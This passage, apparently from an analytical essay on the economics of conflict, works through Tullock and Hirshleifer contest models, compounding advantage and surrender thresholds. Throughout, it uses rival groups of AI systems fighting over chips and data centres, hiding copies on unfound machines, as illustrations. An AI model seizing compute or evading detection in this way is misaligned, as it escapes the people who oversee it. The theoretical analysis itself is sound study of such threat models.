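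History supports Dowd's argument about traders, but the example depends on there being many of them, so that John needs the other merchants more than they need him. When two groups hold all the resources, nobody else can refuse to deal with the one that breaks the agreement, and the injured side can punish it only by fighting. When m is above 1, this punishment gets weaker as the cheat gets stronger, because whatever it seized also helps it win the next round. When m is below 1, an agreement has better prospects because the injured side can expect to recover and retaliate. Dowd does not dispute Hirshleifer's main result, that a social order based on violence tends to be fragile.

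### Repeating the shared-output contest

Shared output can compound too, if each side's income from one round becomes its resources for the next. For example, two groups of AI systems might divide the year's earnings and then spend them on chips. Hirshleifer's shared-output model covers only one round, so the results here come from an original calculation that repeats the additive case, using each side's income as its next endowment. The calculation assumes short-sighted players, who treat every round as the last.

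The ratio after each round is again (f1/f2 × p1/p2)^m, where p1/p2 is now the ratio of resources at the start of the round. But the intensities now change as that ratio changes. A poor side puts everything into fighting, while a rich one fights less intensely because it has more output to lose. This offsets much of the richer side's advantage and raises the threshold from m = 1 to m = 3.

Below m = 3, each round shrinks the lead, so the sides eventually reach parity from any starting point. At m = 2, a lead of 4 to 1 falls to 2.3 to 1, then to 1.2 to 1, and is gone after the third round. Even a lead of 100 to 1 disappears in seven rounds.

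At m = 4, the outcome depends on the start:

| Rounds completed | Lead, starting at 2 to 1 | Lead, starting at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 79 |

The tipping point is about 2.18 to 1, the lower end of the range in which a single round extends the lead. A smaller lead vanishes, and a larger one grows until it reaches the upper end, about 235 to 1. At that ratio, the richer side fights about one sixtieth as intensely as its rival. Putting 1/60 and m = 4 into the formula for a lasting division gives 60^(4/3), or about 235.

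The poorer side therefore never disappears, but it has only 0.4% of the resources. That counts as extinction only if it is below the viability minimum. A group of AI systems whose share of the world's chips fell from a quarter to 0.4% could still run and might even be hard to find, whereas a country that lost territory on that scale could hardly feed its people.

Equal sides also spend a fraction m/(1 + m) of their resources on fighting every round, which leaves the total for the next round at A/(1 + m) times what it was. The productivity level A doesn't affect either side's fighting effort, but it determines whether the total grows or shrinks. To keep the total from shrinking, A must be at least 2 when m = 1 and at least 3 when m = 2. If m = 2 and A is only 2.5, the total shrinks by a sixth each round and is down to 16% after ten rounds. The sides remain equal as they shrink to the viability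 minimum. At the 235-to-1 division, by contrast, fighting uses only about 2% of all resources, and an A of 1.03 is enough for growth.

Better technology would solve the problem if both sides adopted it. But Skaperdas describes work by Gonzalez (2003) in which, under a range of conditions, each side would turn down a superior technology even if it were free, because adopting it would put it at a disadvantage. This resembles the one-round model, in which the productive group fought less and ended with the smaller share.

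The assumption that players are short-sighted matters most when there is a viability minimum. Suppose that m = 2, A = 1, and two sides have 100 and 50 units. In the one-round equilibrium, both commit 50 units to fighting, which is everything the poorer side has, and each gets an income of 25. If the richer side commits 60 instead, its income falls to 23.6 and its rival's to 16.4. A short-sighted player would not do this. A far-sighted one might not either, because the new lead of 1.4 to 1 would vanish in the next round. But if each side needs 20 units to survive, the richer side can give up 1.4 units of income to eliminate its rival permanently, and the rival cannot respond because it has no more units to commit.

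So a side that plans ahead can eliminate its rival at a value of m at which short-sighted players would reach parity. Garfinkel and Skaperdas similarly argue that fighting can change the rivals' positions long into the future in a way that a series of short-term settlements does not. A side that cares enough about the future may therefore choose to fight even when settling would leave it better off today.

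Foresight can also make players more restrained, as it did for the pairs in the laboratory who learned to cooperate. It is hard to say in general which effect is stronger. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010), in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, extend Hirshleifer's models to a continuous-time game. They find a unique equilibrium strategy when players can respond only to the current state of the conflict, which excludes promises and punishments based on past behaviour. Neither m = 1 nor m = 3 should be treated as exact for players who plan ahead.

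### Losing the will to compete

Inequality can grow even when winners have nothing to reinvest. In Papazyan's model, each member of a society inherits a stock of power, which wears away unless they keep investing in it. Power raises the chance of winning each period's prize, but the winner consumes the prize, so winning doesn't add to their stock. Instead, each player's incentive to invest changes over time.

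The model uses the difference form, in which a small unit of extra power raises a player's chance of winning, p, by about k × p × (1 − p), where k is decisiveness. The gain is largest at even odds. Two evenly matched rivals each gain about 0.25k from another unit, so both keep investing and neither gets ahead. Papazyan calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When the odds are 95 to 5, each gains less than 0.05k, because the leader is already likely to win and the follower is likely to lose even with another unit. This is known as the discouragement effect.

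Acemoglu and Robinson used these two forces to explain how a state and its citizens either keep each other in balance or end up with one dominating the other. Papazyan extends their analysis to any number of players and finds that equality always becomes unstable once the society is large enough. Only dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies, in which a few players share power, remain stable.

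The formula suggests why the number of contestants matters. In a group of ten equals, each has a 10% chance of winning and gains 0.09k from extra power. A member who gets ahead and reaches 20% gains 0.16k, while one who slips to 5% gains less than 0.05k. The member who is ahead therefore has more reason to invest than the others, and the gap widens. This can't happen with only two players, because both gain the same amount from extra power. At odds of 60 to 40, for example, each gains 0.24k.

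Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that the powerful can acquire more power at a lower cost, but Papazyan's results hold without this assumption. They also hold for players who look ahead, as long as the players are not extremely patient. The results do depend on nobody stepping in to limit the competition, and on extra power becoming more expensive the faster a player acquires it. A group of AI systems that can copy itself cheaply may not face such rising costs.

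If the result carries over to AI systems, it weakens the argument in *The Polarity Problem* that people would be safer with a tenth of all superintelligent systems on their side. A world of many roughly equal systems might not stay that way, and the systems on people's side could be among those that give up.

### An experiment with and without reinvestment

Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024), in *Ruling the Roost*, tested what happens when people can use their winnings to gain power later. They had 456 students in Singapore play a thirty-round game in groups of six. In every round except the last, each group held an election and the winner received a chicken, which lived for five rounds and laid two eggs in each. Players could exchange the eggs for money at the end.

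In the patronage version, candidates could promise the eggs laid that round to the voter who decided the election, while in the other version they could promise nothing. The rules were otherwise the same, so the experiment isolates the link that makes advantages compound.

| | With patronage | Without patronage |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens won by the top player | 49.5% | 20.2% |
| Chickens won by the bottom player | 2.1% | 12.8% |
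| Effect of winning a tied election on the chance of winning later ones | +12.8 points | −6.9 points |

The last row is the best evidence that winning itself made the difference, because chance decided between candidates with equal votes. With patronage, the lucky ones went on to win more elections than the unlucky ones. A simple link between early and late victories would prove little, since good players win more often in any game. The effect was similar, at 15.8 points, in the very first elections, when nobody had a record to judge. Without patronage, voters seem to have spread the wins among the candidates, as the results were more equal than if winners had been drawn at random.

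With patronage, a gap also grew between men and women. They won about equally often in the early rounds, but the ratio of the women's win rate to the men's fell by 1.3% per round, or 37.7% over the whole game. The players knew each other only by names such as Mushroom and Leek, so discrimination cannot explain the gap. Akerlof and colleagues attribute it to slight differences in playing style that patronage compounded. Without patronage, they found no significant difference between men and women.

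In theory, the patronage game should have been even more unequal. If players care only about their own eggs and voters always take the best offer, whoever wins the first election wins every later one unopposed, without giving away any eggs. Some players came close to this. At some point, 87% of the patronage groups had a "lord", a player who owned at least four of the five living chickens. But lords held on for an average of 10 rounds instead of the predicted 25, faced challengers in 88% of the elections they ran in, and promised away 35% of their eggs.

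Generosity explains little of this. In 70% of the cases where a lord fell, the lord had run again and made the largest offer, but the voters chose somebody else. They gave up eggs to keep one player from owning everything. Other players can break a compounding advantage this way if they are willing to accept the loss and can agree on a challenger, but a conflict between two sides has no other players to do so.

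## Fighting over a fixed prize: when the weaker side drops out

In many conflicts, the value of the prize doesn't depend on how hard anyone fights for it. Two companies may lobby for the same licence, or two groups of AI systems may try to break into the same data centre. Economists usually model such a conflict as a Tullock contest, in which two rivals put effort into winning a prize of fixed value. The ratio form determines each side's chance of winning, and neither side recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses.

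Unlike in the shared-output model, a side in this contest keeps whatever it doesn't spend. A side that stays out therefore gives up only its chance of winning, and the weaker side begins to stay out once the conflict is decisive enough.

### A lower value or a higher cost

The stronger side values the prize at V1 and the weaker side values it at V2, both measured in units of effort. Side 1's average profit is p1 × V1 − F1, and side 2's is p2 × V2 − F2. The ratio w = V2/V1 lies between 0 and 1. In the running example, the prize is worth 100 units to the stronger side and 50 to the weaker, so w = 0.5. A data centre might be worth twice as much to one group of AI systems as to another because the first group's software already runs on its chips.

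A higher cost of effort has the same effect as a lower value. Suppose both sides value the prize at 100, but the cost per unit of effort is 1 for side 1 and 2 for side 2. Side 2's profit is then 100 × p2 − 2 × F2, which is twice 50 × p2 − F2. Doubling a profit doesn't change which level of effort makes it largest, so side 2 behaves like a side that values the prize at 50 and has a cost of 1 per unit. A group with w = 0.5 may therefore want the prize half as much as its rival, or want it equally and be half as efficient at fighting.

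"Weaker" in this sense does not mean poorer. As long as both sides can afford their best effort, neither side's wealth affects the outcome.

### Where the weaker side stops making a profit

Each side adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. One more unit of effort raises side 1's chance of winning by m × p1 × p2 / F1, which is worth V1 times as much. Setting this equal to the cost of one unit, and doing the same for side 2, gives:

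F1 = m × p1 × p2 × V1 and F2 = m × p1 × p2 × V2

Both sides spend the same fraction of what the prize is worth to them. The ratio of their efforts, F2/F1, is therefore w, and the weaker side's odds of winning are w^m. In the example with m = 1, the stronger side spends 22.2 units and the weaker side 11.1. The weaker side wins a third of the time, which is worth 16.7 units on average and leaves it an average profit of 5.6.

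Putting F2 into the weaker side's profit gives p2 × V2 × (1 − m × p1). This is positive only while m × p1 is below 1. Since p1 = 1/(1 + w^m), the weaker side's profit reaches zero exactly where:

m = 1 + w^m

At a higher m, these efforts would leave the weaker side with a loss, so it would do better to commit nothing. But it can't stay out for certain, because the stronger side would then cut its own effort to almost nothing, and the weaker side would gain by fighting. The value of m above which this happens is the first threshold of the Tullock contest. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) explains that up to this threshold there is one equilibrium, in which both sides fight for certain. Above it, at least one side has to randomize.

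| w | Both sides fight for certain up to m = | Weaker side's chance of winning at that m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% |

Greater inequality lowers the threshold toward 1 but never below it. When m is at most 1, the first small amount of effort raises a side's chance of winning more than any later amount of the same size, so even a side that has almost no chance of winning gains by committing a little. When m is above 1, small efforts barely raise that chance. A side that commits a tenth of its rival's effort wins 9% of the time at m = 1 and 3% at m = 1.5. At the higher value, it has to commit a substantial amount to have a real chance, and a side that values the prize much less than its rival may not find that worthwhile.

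In the contest over productive resources, one side went extinct at m = 1. At the same point in the Tullock contest, a very weak side only starts to drop out some of the time.

Wang (2010), in *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, calculates that the weaker side's average profit falls steadily from half of the prize to nothing as m, the contest's decisiveness, rises from 0 to the threshold. If the two sides are similar in strength, the stronger side's profit falls too, because both fight harder. The stronger side benefits from every increase in m only when the gap between them is large.

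### Fighting some of the time

Between the first threshold and m = 2, the stronger side commits a fixed amount of effort, and the weaker side randomizes between one fixed amount and nothing. Wang constructed this equilibrium, and Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proved that it is the only one. Feng and Lu (2017), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in two-player asymmetric Tullock contests with intermediate discriminatory power*, also examine whether the equilibrium is unique.

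The weaker side will randomize only if fighting and staying out are equally good, so fighting must break even, meaning F2 = p2 × V2. Its effort must also be optimal, so F2 = m × p1 × p2 × V2, as before. Both conditions hold only if p1 = 1/m. So when the weaker side fights, it wins with probability 1 − 1/m and spends that same fraction of V2.

How often it fights depends on the stronger side. If the weaker side fought more often, the stronger side would commit more effort and fighting would become unprofitable. If it fought less often, the stronger side would relax and the weaker side would want to fight every time. The two balance when the weaker side fights with probability:

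w × (m − 1)^(−1/m)

With w = 0.5 and m = 1.5, the stronger side always commits 26.5 units. The weaker side commits 16.7 units in 79% of contests and nothing in the other 21%. It wins a third of the contests it enters, or 26% of all contests.

The next table follows the 100-to-50 example through every range of m:

| m | Stronger side's average effort | How often the weaker side fights | Its average effort when it fights | Its overall chance of winning | Weaker side's profit | Stronger side's profit |
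|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.1 | always | 6.1 | 41% | 14.6 | 46.4 |
| 1 | 22.2 | always | 11.1 | 33% | 5.6 | 44.4 |
| 1.38 | 27.7 | always | 13.9 | 28% | 0 | 44.6 |
| 1.5 | 26.5 | 79% | 16.7 | 26% | 0 | 47.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25% | 0 | 50 |
| above 2 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25% | 0 | 50 |

As m rises from the threshold to 2, the weaker side fights less often but harder. By m = 2, it enters only half of the contests, but when it does, it matches the stronger side's effort and has even odds. Its overall chance of winning falls only from 28% to 25%, so a rival who looked only at how often it entered would overestimate its decline.

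### Why nothing changes above m = 2

The last row of the table covers every m above 2, including the all-pay auction. It is easiest to start there and work back.

In the 100-to-50 example, the weaker side will never commit more than 50 units, so the stronger side has no reason to commit more than that either. In equilibrium, the stronger side draws its effort at random from 0 to 50, with every amount equally likely. If the weaker side commits 20 units, it wins 40% of the time, which is worth 20 units to it. It likewise breaks even on average at any other amount up to 50, so it is willing to stay out. It does so half of the time and otherwise also draws an amount from 0 to 50.

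The stronger side has no better choice either. If it commits 20 units, it wins the 50% of contests in which the weaker side stays out and 40% of the rest, or 70% in total. That is worth 70 units on average, for a profit of 50. If it commits 40, it wins 90% of the time and again makes 50.

The weaker side fights with probability w. When it fights, it wins half the time, so its chance of winning is w/2. The stronger side's average profit is V1 − V2, the difference between how much the two sides value the prize, so a small advantage is worth little in a very decisive contest. A side that values the prize at 100 earns an average of 10 against a rival who values it at 90, and nothing against a rival who also values it at 100.

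Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, showed that these averages also hold in a wide class of less decisive contests, where the higher effort does not always win. This class includes the Tullock contest at every m from 2 upward. Wang adapts their proof to rivals with unequal costs.

The proof begins with two equal sides that both value the prize at 50. When m is at least 2, there is an equilibrium in which, on average, each side spends 25 units and gains nothing. The proof then raises one side's value to 100, making it the stronger side, but keeps its strategy the same. The weaker side therefore faces the same opposition as before and still gains nothing on average by fighting, so it is willing to stay out half of the time. When it stays out, the stronger side wins however little it spends. When it fights, the prize is worth twice as much to the stronger side as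 before, but this happens only half as often. These two changes cancel, so the stronger side gains as much from each extra unit of effort as before, and its original strategy is still its best choice.

When m is above 2, equal rivals have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and on average their combined spending is no more than the prize is worth. For a long time, economists did not know what the rivals would do in this case. The usual formula has each side commit m/4 of the prize, which at m = 3 adds up to one and a half times the prize. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that this is not an equilibrium, because either side would do better by committing nothing.

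These mixed strategies differ greatly from those of the all-pay auction. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, proved that equal rivals choose at random from infinitely many separate amounts that approach zero. At m = 3, a side commits 60% of the prize's value in 79% of cases, 14% in another 14% of cases, and less in the rest, but never an amount in between. An effort of 30%, for example, would be too small to beat a rival who commits 60% and larger than necessary against one who commits very little. Ewerhart describes this as the disadvantage of being "halfhearted". At higher m, the amounts are closer together and each is less likely, so the pattern comes to resemble the even spread of the all-pay auction.

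*On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) proves that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomized strategies. For m above 2, w/2 is therefore the only chance of winning that the model predicts for the weaker side.

So no level of decisiveness wholly excludes the weaker side from a Tullock contest. Even when the higher effort always wins, a weaker side with w = 0.1 wins 5% of the time, because its rival also saves effort and sometimes commits very little. Under the difference form, however, the weaker side may be certain to surrender.

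Winning some of the time doesn't make the weaker side any better off. With w = 0.5, it could win a quarter of a long series of contracts and end up with no more than if it had never bid. If it can't survive without the prize, a single loss eliminates it.

### When the weaker side can't spend more

A side can be weak because its costs are high or because its budget is small. A side with high costs could commit more but doesn't find it worthwhile, whereas a small budget may keep a side from committing as much as it wants.

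Suppose m = 1 and both sides value the prize at 100 units. If each unit of effort costs the weaker side ten times as much as its rival, it commits less than one unit and wins 9% of the time. If it instead has the same costs as its rival but only 10 units to spend, it spends all 10. Its rival's best response is to spend about 22. The weaker side then wins 32% of the time, makes an expected profit of about 22 units, and would borrow to fight harder if it could.

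At high m, a budget limit becomes a worse handicap than a high cost. Take an all-pay auction in which both sides value the prize at 100 and the weaker side has only 50 units. The stronger side can guarantee a win by committing just over 50. In equilibrium, it does so half of the time and otherwise commits a random amount from 0 to 50. The weaker side stays out half of the time, as before, and otherwise also commits a random amount from 0 to 50. It can win only when both sides choose at random, which happens a quarter of the time, and it then has even odds, so its overall chance of winning is 12.5%. That is half its chance when its handicap was a high cost. With a budget of 10 units, its chance is 0.5%, compared with 5% for a side whose costs are ten times its rival's.

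The difference is greatest in a fight for survival, where neither side has any use for resources it holds back, so both commit everything. The weaker side never drops out, but the w/2 minimum no longer applies because its rival doesn't hold back either. At m = 10, a side with half its rival's resources wins only 0.1% of the time.

The kind of handicap a group of AI systems has probably depends on how fast the conflict moves. In a fight that lasts a few days, the group can't build or buy more chips, so its computing power is a hard limit. Over several years it could get more, so its disadvantage would be closer to a high cost. A weaker group might therefore have a fair chance of winning a slow conflict but almost no chance of winning a sudden one, even if both conflicts were equally decisive.

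### Does inequality discourage effort?

Economists often generalize from results like these. They argue that the discouragement effect, which also appeared in Papazyan's model, lowers total effort whenever rivals are unequal, because the weaker side cuts back and the stronger side can then relax. Contest organizers use this argument to justify helping weaker competitors.

It also gives them a reason to make a contest less decisive. In 2001, the International Table Tennis Federation shortened games from 21 points to 11. According to Wang, this was partly because shorter games leave more to luck, which gave other teams more incentive to try against the dominant Chinese players. Wang calculates that when one side's costs are six times the other's, total effort peaks at m = 0.86, before the weaker side begins to drop out at m = 1.13. But if w is above about 0.28, total effort rises until the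 first threshold. In the 100-to-50 example, it rises from 18 units at m = 0.5 to 42 at the threshold, then falls to 37.5 at m = 2.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the general claim that inequality lowers total effort has no robust basis in theory, at least for contests that happen only once. The effect depends on what one changes to create the inequality. In a Tullock contest with m = 1, total effort is V1 × V2 / (V1 + V2). If both sides value the prize at 100, total effort is 50 units. If one side's value then drops to 50, total effort falls to 33.3, as the discouragement effect predicts. But if the other side's value then rises to 200, total effort increases to 40, even though the contest is more unequal. This last change does discourage the weaker side, which cuts its effort from 11 units to 8, but the stronger side more than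 makes up for it by raising its effort from 22 to 32.

Whether inequality appears to reduce total spending depends on which average value is held constant. Two sides that value the prize at 100 and 60 spend 37.5 units in total. Two equal sides with the same arithmetic mean, 80 each, would spend 40, so inequality seems to reduce spending. That difference disappears if the equal sides instead have the same harmonic mean, 75 each, because they would also spend 37.5.

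Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example in which inequality always raises total effort. One side has an advantage that multiplies the effect of its own effort and reduces the effect of its rival's. With a 10% advantage, the stronger side works 10% harder than it would against an equal and the weaker side works about 9% less, so total effort rises slightly. Among the widely used models they examine, only a Tullock contest in which the sides differ in skill, rather than in costs or values, exactly fits the standard story that both sides cut back as they become less equal.

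Their objection applies to contests in which both sides settle on definite amounts of effort. In the Tullock contest, they do so when m is at or below the first threshold. Above that threshold, the weaker side still stays out some of the time, regardless of how total effort changes.

Whether the weaker side drops out depends more on what the two sides know about each other. In an all-pay auction where both sides' values for the prize are common knowledge, raising the stronger side's value never increases either side's average spending. If the weaker side values the prize at 50, the stronger side spends 25 units on average whether its own value is 100 or 500, while the weaker side's average spending falls from 12.5 units to 2.5. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) studies the case where each side knows only its own value, which could be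 anything from zero up to some maximum. If the two sides start out equal, a small increase in one side's maximum makes both spend more on average. This holds however small the uncertainty is, as long as every value in the range remains possible.

Nobody drops out in Kirkegaard's version. Any side that wants the prize at all commits something, because its rival might want it even less. This result relies on the range of possible values starting at zero, which Kirkegaard acknowledges is an important assumption. If both sides badly need the prize and know it, the weaker side can't hope for an uninterested rival. And as the most the stronger side might value the prize becomes very large, the weaker side's chance of winning approaches zero, just as it does when the values are known.

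### What happens in practice

Baye and colleagues used their new equilibrium to re-examine an experiment by Millner and Pratt on very decisive Tullock contests. Pairs of subjects competed for an $8 prize, with m set at 1 or 3. At m = 1, theory predicts that each subject will spend $2 on average, and they spent $2.24. At m = 3, Millner and Pratt expected $6 from the usual formula, but subjects spent $3.34. The correct equilibrium puts average spending at no more than $4, so the subjects' behaviour was much closer to theory than it first appeared.

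This is good evidence that people don't spend more than the prize is worth just because a contest is decisive, but it is weak evidence about dropping out. People could have averaged 3.34 dollars by mixing large efforts with very small ones, as the equilibrium requires, or by making the moderate efforts that it rules out. The two sides also valued the prize equally, so neither had the weaker side's reason to drop out.

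Studies conflict on how athletes perform when a much stronger competitor takes part. In the studies Drugov and Ryvkin list, golfers and chess players did worse, while sprinters and swimmers did better. These studies measure how well people perform once they are competing, not whether they enter.

The attack-and-defence experiment by Carter and Anderton comes closer, since it included a treatment in which the attackers' best choice was to stay out. But those attackers chose after seeing the defence, whereas the weaker side in a Tullock contest has to decide without knowing what its rival will commit. In equilibrium, its choice also has to be unpredictable.

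## Contests decided by the difference in force: when the weaker side surrenders

In a Tullock contest, where the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, the weaker side may stay out some of the time, but never with certainty. Yet countries sometimes surrender without a fight, and many rivals never fight at all. Hirshleifer counted this against the ratio form and offered the difference form as an alternative. In that form, the outcome depends on the gap between the two efforts, and a side that commits nothing still gets something. Surrendering can then make sense even when nothing will appease the aggressor.

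Hirshleifer also had a military reason for using the difference form. An army gains enormously when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, and in this form extra force has its greatest effect when the two sides are equal. With decisiveness at k = 0.04, moving from 10 units behind to 10 ahead raises a side's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The same 20-unit gain raises it only from 92% to 96% when the side is already 60 ahead. In the ratio form, extra effort has its greatest effect while a side is still behind, at 58% of the rival's effort when m = 2 and 88% when m = 4.

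Hirshleifer cites as evidence Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Dupuy's curves are generally steepest near equal forces, with a small displacement that Dupuy attributes to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit. This evidence comes from only one war, and it supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

### When each form fits

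Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit fights under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expects the difference form to fit better when the losing side has a refuge, such as mountains the winner can't reach, when information is imperfect, or when the winner gets tired or distracted. A group of AI systems could take refuge in a data centre in a country its rival can't reach, or by running copies on machines its rival hasn't found.

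These are good reasons to think that losers often keep something, but weaker reasons for the separate claim that success depends on the difference in force rather than the ratio.

### Why only one side fights

Suppose again that two sides compete for a fixed prize and that each unit of effort costs one unit. As in Papazyan's model, one more unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about k × p1 × p2. This is the same for both sides, because a unit added by either changes the gap by the same amount. If both were fighting and both had chosen their best effort, each would have pushed its effort to the point where another unit was worth exactly what it cost:

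k × p1 × p2 × V1 = 1 and k × p1 × p2 × V2 = 1

The two equations can't both hold if V1 and V2 differ. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 units to the stronger side and 100 to the weaker, and k = 0.04. The stronger side's equation requires p1 × p2 to be 1/16, and the weaker side's requires it to be 1/4.

Even when both sides value the prize equally, they can't both fight at their best effort. Whenever fighting is worthwhile, a side's best effort exceeds its rival's by a fixed amount, which can't be true of both sides at once.

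In the example, the weaker side commits no effort. An extra unit of effort helps it most at even odds, where it raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. That gain is worth one unit, which only equals the effort spent, and at any other odds the gain is worth less. The stronger side can therefore treat its rival's effort as fixed at zero. It raises its own effort until p1 × p2, the product of the two sides' chances of winning, falls to 1/16. This happens at 65.8 units, where the stronger side has a 93.3% chance of winning and the weaker side has a 6.7% chance.

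The stronger side's profit is 307.4 units and the weaker side's is 6.7. To resist, the weaker side would have to commit far more than it could gain. If it committed 90 units against its rival's 65.8, it would win 72% of the time but still lose about 18 units on average.

The weaker side's surrender depends on effort having a constant cost per unit. Hirshleifer notes that both sides may fight if each extra unit costs more than the last. Suppose the cost of another unit is proportional to the effort already committed. The first unit then costs almost nothing, so neither side surrenders outright, and a side that values the prize four times as much as its rival commits four times as much effort. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) also find equilibria in which both sides exert effort in difference-form contests where rivals try to persuade an audience.

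Surrender is also more attractive because the leader's effort makes the trailing side's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026) call this suppression in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* and show that the ratio form has it at every m. They propose a formula that also allows empowerment, in which the leader's effort makes the trailing side's effort more effective. For instance, in a patent race with weak protection, a trailing firm can learn from the leader's research. A weaker group of AI systems that could copy its attacker's tools might be in a similar position and have less reason to surrender.

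### Peace and how it ends

If neither side commits anything, the difference form gives each of them half. The first unit of effort then raises a side's chance of winning by k/4, which is worth k × V/4. Neither side gains by starting a fight if this is no more than the unit costs, so peace is an equilibrium when both values are at most:

4/k

With k = 0.04 the limit is 100. Two sides that each value the prize at 100 can share it without spending anything and profit by 50 each. This is never possible under the ratio form, because either side could take the whole prize from an unarmed rival with the smallest commitment.

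Raising k lowers the limit. At k = 0.05 the limit is 80, so the same two rivals would no longer be at peace, even though neither wants the prize more than before. Each now has reason to arm because a small lead in force is more valuable.

### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Hirshleifer solved only the cases in which each side settles on a definite effort. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, completed the solution more than thirty years later, proving that the contest always has exactly one equilibrium and that it takes one of four forms:

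- **Peace.** Neither side commits anything. This happens when both values are at most 4/k.
- **Submission.** The stronger side commits a definite amount and the weaker side nothing. The stronger side's value must be above 4/k, and the weaker side's must be below a limit that rises with the stronger side's value.
- **Insurgency.** The weaker side's value is above that limit, but the stronger side's is still much higher. The stronger side commits a definite amount, and the weaker side usually commits nothing but occasionally attacks with more force than its rival has committed.
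- **War.** Both values are above 4/k and too close together for submission or insurgency. Both sides choose their efforts at random.

The prize value below which the weaker side surrenders can be well above 4/k. In Hirshleifer's example, the weaker side would still surrender if it valued the prize at 130 instead of 100. At 130, some amount of fighting would be better for it than slightly more or slightly less, but surrendering would be better still. It would fight only if it valued the prize at more than about 137.

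Ewerhart's conditions imply that the two sides in the 400-to-100 example are at peace up to k = 0.01. The weaker side surrenders when k is between 0.01 and about 0.059, there is insurgency from there to about 0.067, and there is war at higher values.

| k | Outcome | Stronger side commits | Weaker side commits | Weaker side's share or chance | Stronger side's profit | Weaker side's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
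| 0.005 | Peace | 0 | 0 | 50% | 200 | 50 |
| 0.02 | Submission | 88.1 | 0 | 14.6% | 253 | 14.6 |
| 0.04 | Submission | 65.8 | 0 | 6.7% | 307 | 6.7 |
| 0.055 | Submission | 54.4 | 0 | 4.8% | 326 | 4.8 |
| 0.0625 | Insurgency | 54.6 | 76.8, in 7% of cases | 8.6% | 311 | 3.2 |
| No limit (all-pay auction) | War | random, 0 to 100 | random, 0 to 100, in 25% of cases | 12.5% | 300 | 0 |

So as decisiveness (k) rises, the weaker side first surrenders and then fights again. It fights again partly because surrender leaves it with less and less. It also needs fewer units to overtake its rival, because the stronger side can win nearly everything with a small lead and so commits fewer units itself. At k = 0.0625, the weaker side can win 80% of the time by committing 76.8 units, which on average leaves it exactly as well off as surrendering.

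The weaker side's chance of winning therefore rises again, from 4.4% at the end of the submission range to 12.5% in the all-pay auction. It gains nothing from this, because its expected spending equals its expected winnings. The stronger side is worse off too, since its profit peaks at about 330 units, just before the weaker side begins to resist.

Ewerhart proves that, as k grows without bound, the two profits always approach V1 − V2 and zero, as in the all-pay auction. In the Tullock contest, they reach these values at m = 2 and stay there as m increases. The two formulas therefore give nearly the same profits when a contest has very little noise.

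During an insurgency, the stronger side commits just enough to make its rival indifferent between attacking and staying out. If the prize becomes more valuable to the stronger side, attacks become rarer but stay the same size. If it becomes more valuable to the weaker side, attacks become larger and more frequent. Insurgency turns into war when the stronger side can do as well by occasionally withdrawing, by sometimes committing much more, or by slightly raising or lowering its usual effort.

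This intermediate stage depends on the kind of noise. Ewerhart assumes a smooth bell-shaped distribution, which covers both Hirshleifer's formula and normally distributed noise. If the noise is uniform, meaning every amount within a range is equally likely, insurgency occurs only when the weaker side's value is exactly at the limit for peace. A rise in that value would then almost always take the two sides straight from submission to war.

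Even unsophisticated players can reach these outcomes. Ewerhart shows that if each side keeps choosing its best response to the record of the other's past efforts, both will, over time, use each level of effort about as often as they would in equilibrium. This makes the predictions more plausible for AI systems that interact many times, though less so for a single decisive clash.

### Better weapons

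Making a side's effort twice as effective, or half as costly, has the same effect on the type of equilibrium as doubling the value that side puts on the prize, so better weapons alone can end a peace.

When k = 0.04, two sides that both value the prize at 80 are at peace, and each has a profit of 40. If both sides' weapons become 50% more effective, each side behaves as if it valued the prize at 120. This is above the limit of 100, so they go to war, and each fights about 62% of the time. They still win equally often, but their average profits fall to about 24.

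If only one side gets the better weapons, the other surrenders and keeps 30% of the prize. Its profit falls from 40 to 24, while the better-armed side's rises only to 42, because it spends most of what it takes from the other side on the force needed to take it. Each side therefore gains little by getting ahead, though neither would choose to fall behind.

Cheaper weapons can also lead the weaker side to stop submitting. In the 400-to-100 example with k = 0.04, it begins to attack once its cost per unit of effort falls by more than about 27%. Ewerhart suggests a parallel in colonial North America, where the fur trade made firearms affordable for Native Americans.

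Technology can also make a conflict more peaceful. A large enough advance on one side can turn war into submission, and Ewerhart mentions the common view that the atomic bomb helped end the Second World War. More uncertainty can turn war into peace, as when the fighting at Troy stopped at nightfall. But Ewerhart found it much harder to think of conflicts that better weapons had ended peacefully than of conflicts they had started. He chose his historical cases to fit the model, so they illustrate it rather than test it.

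### Does the size of the conflict matter?

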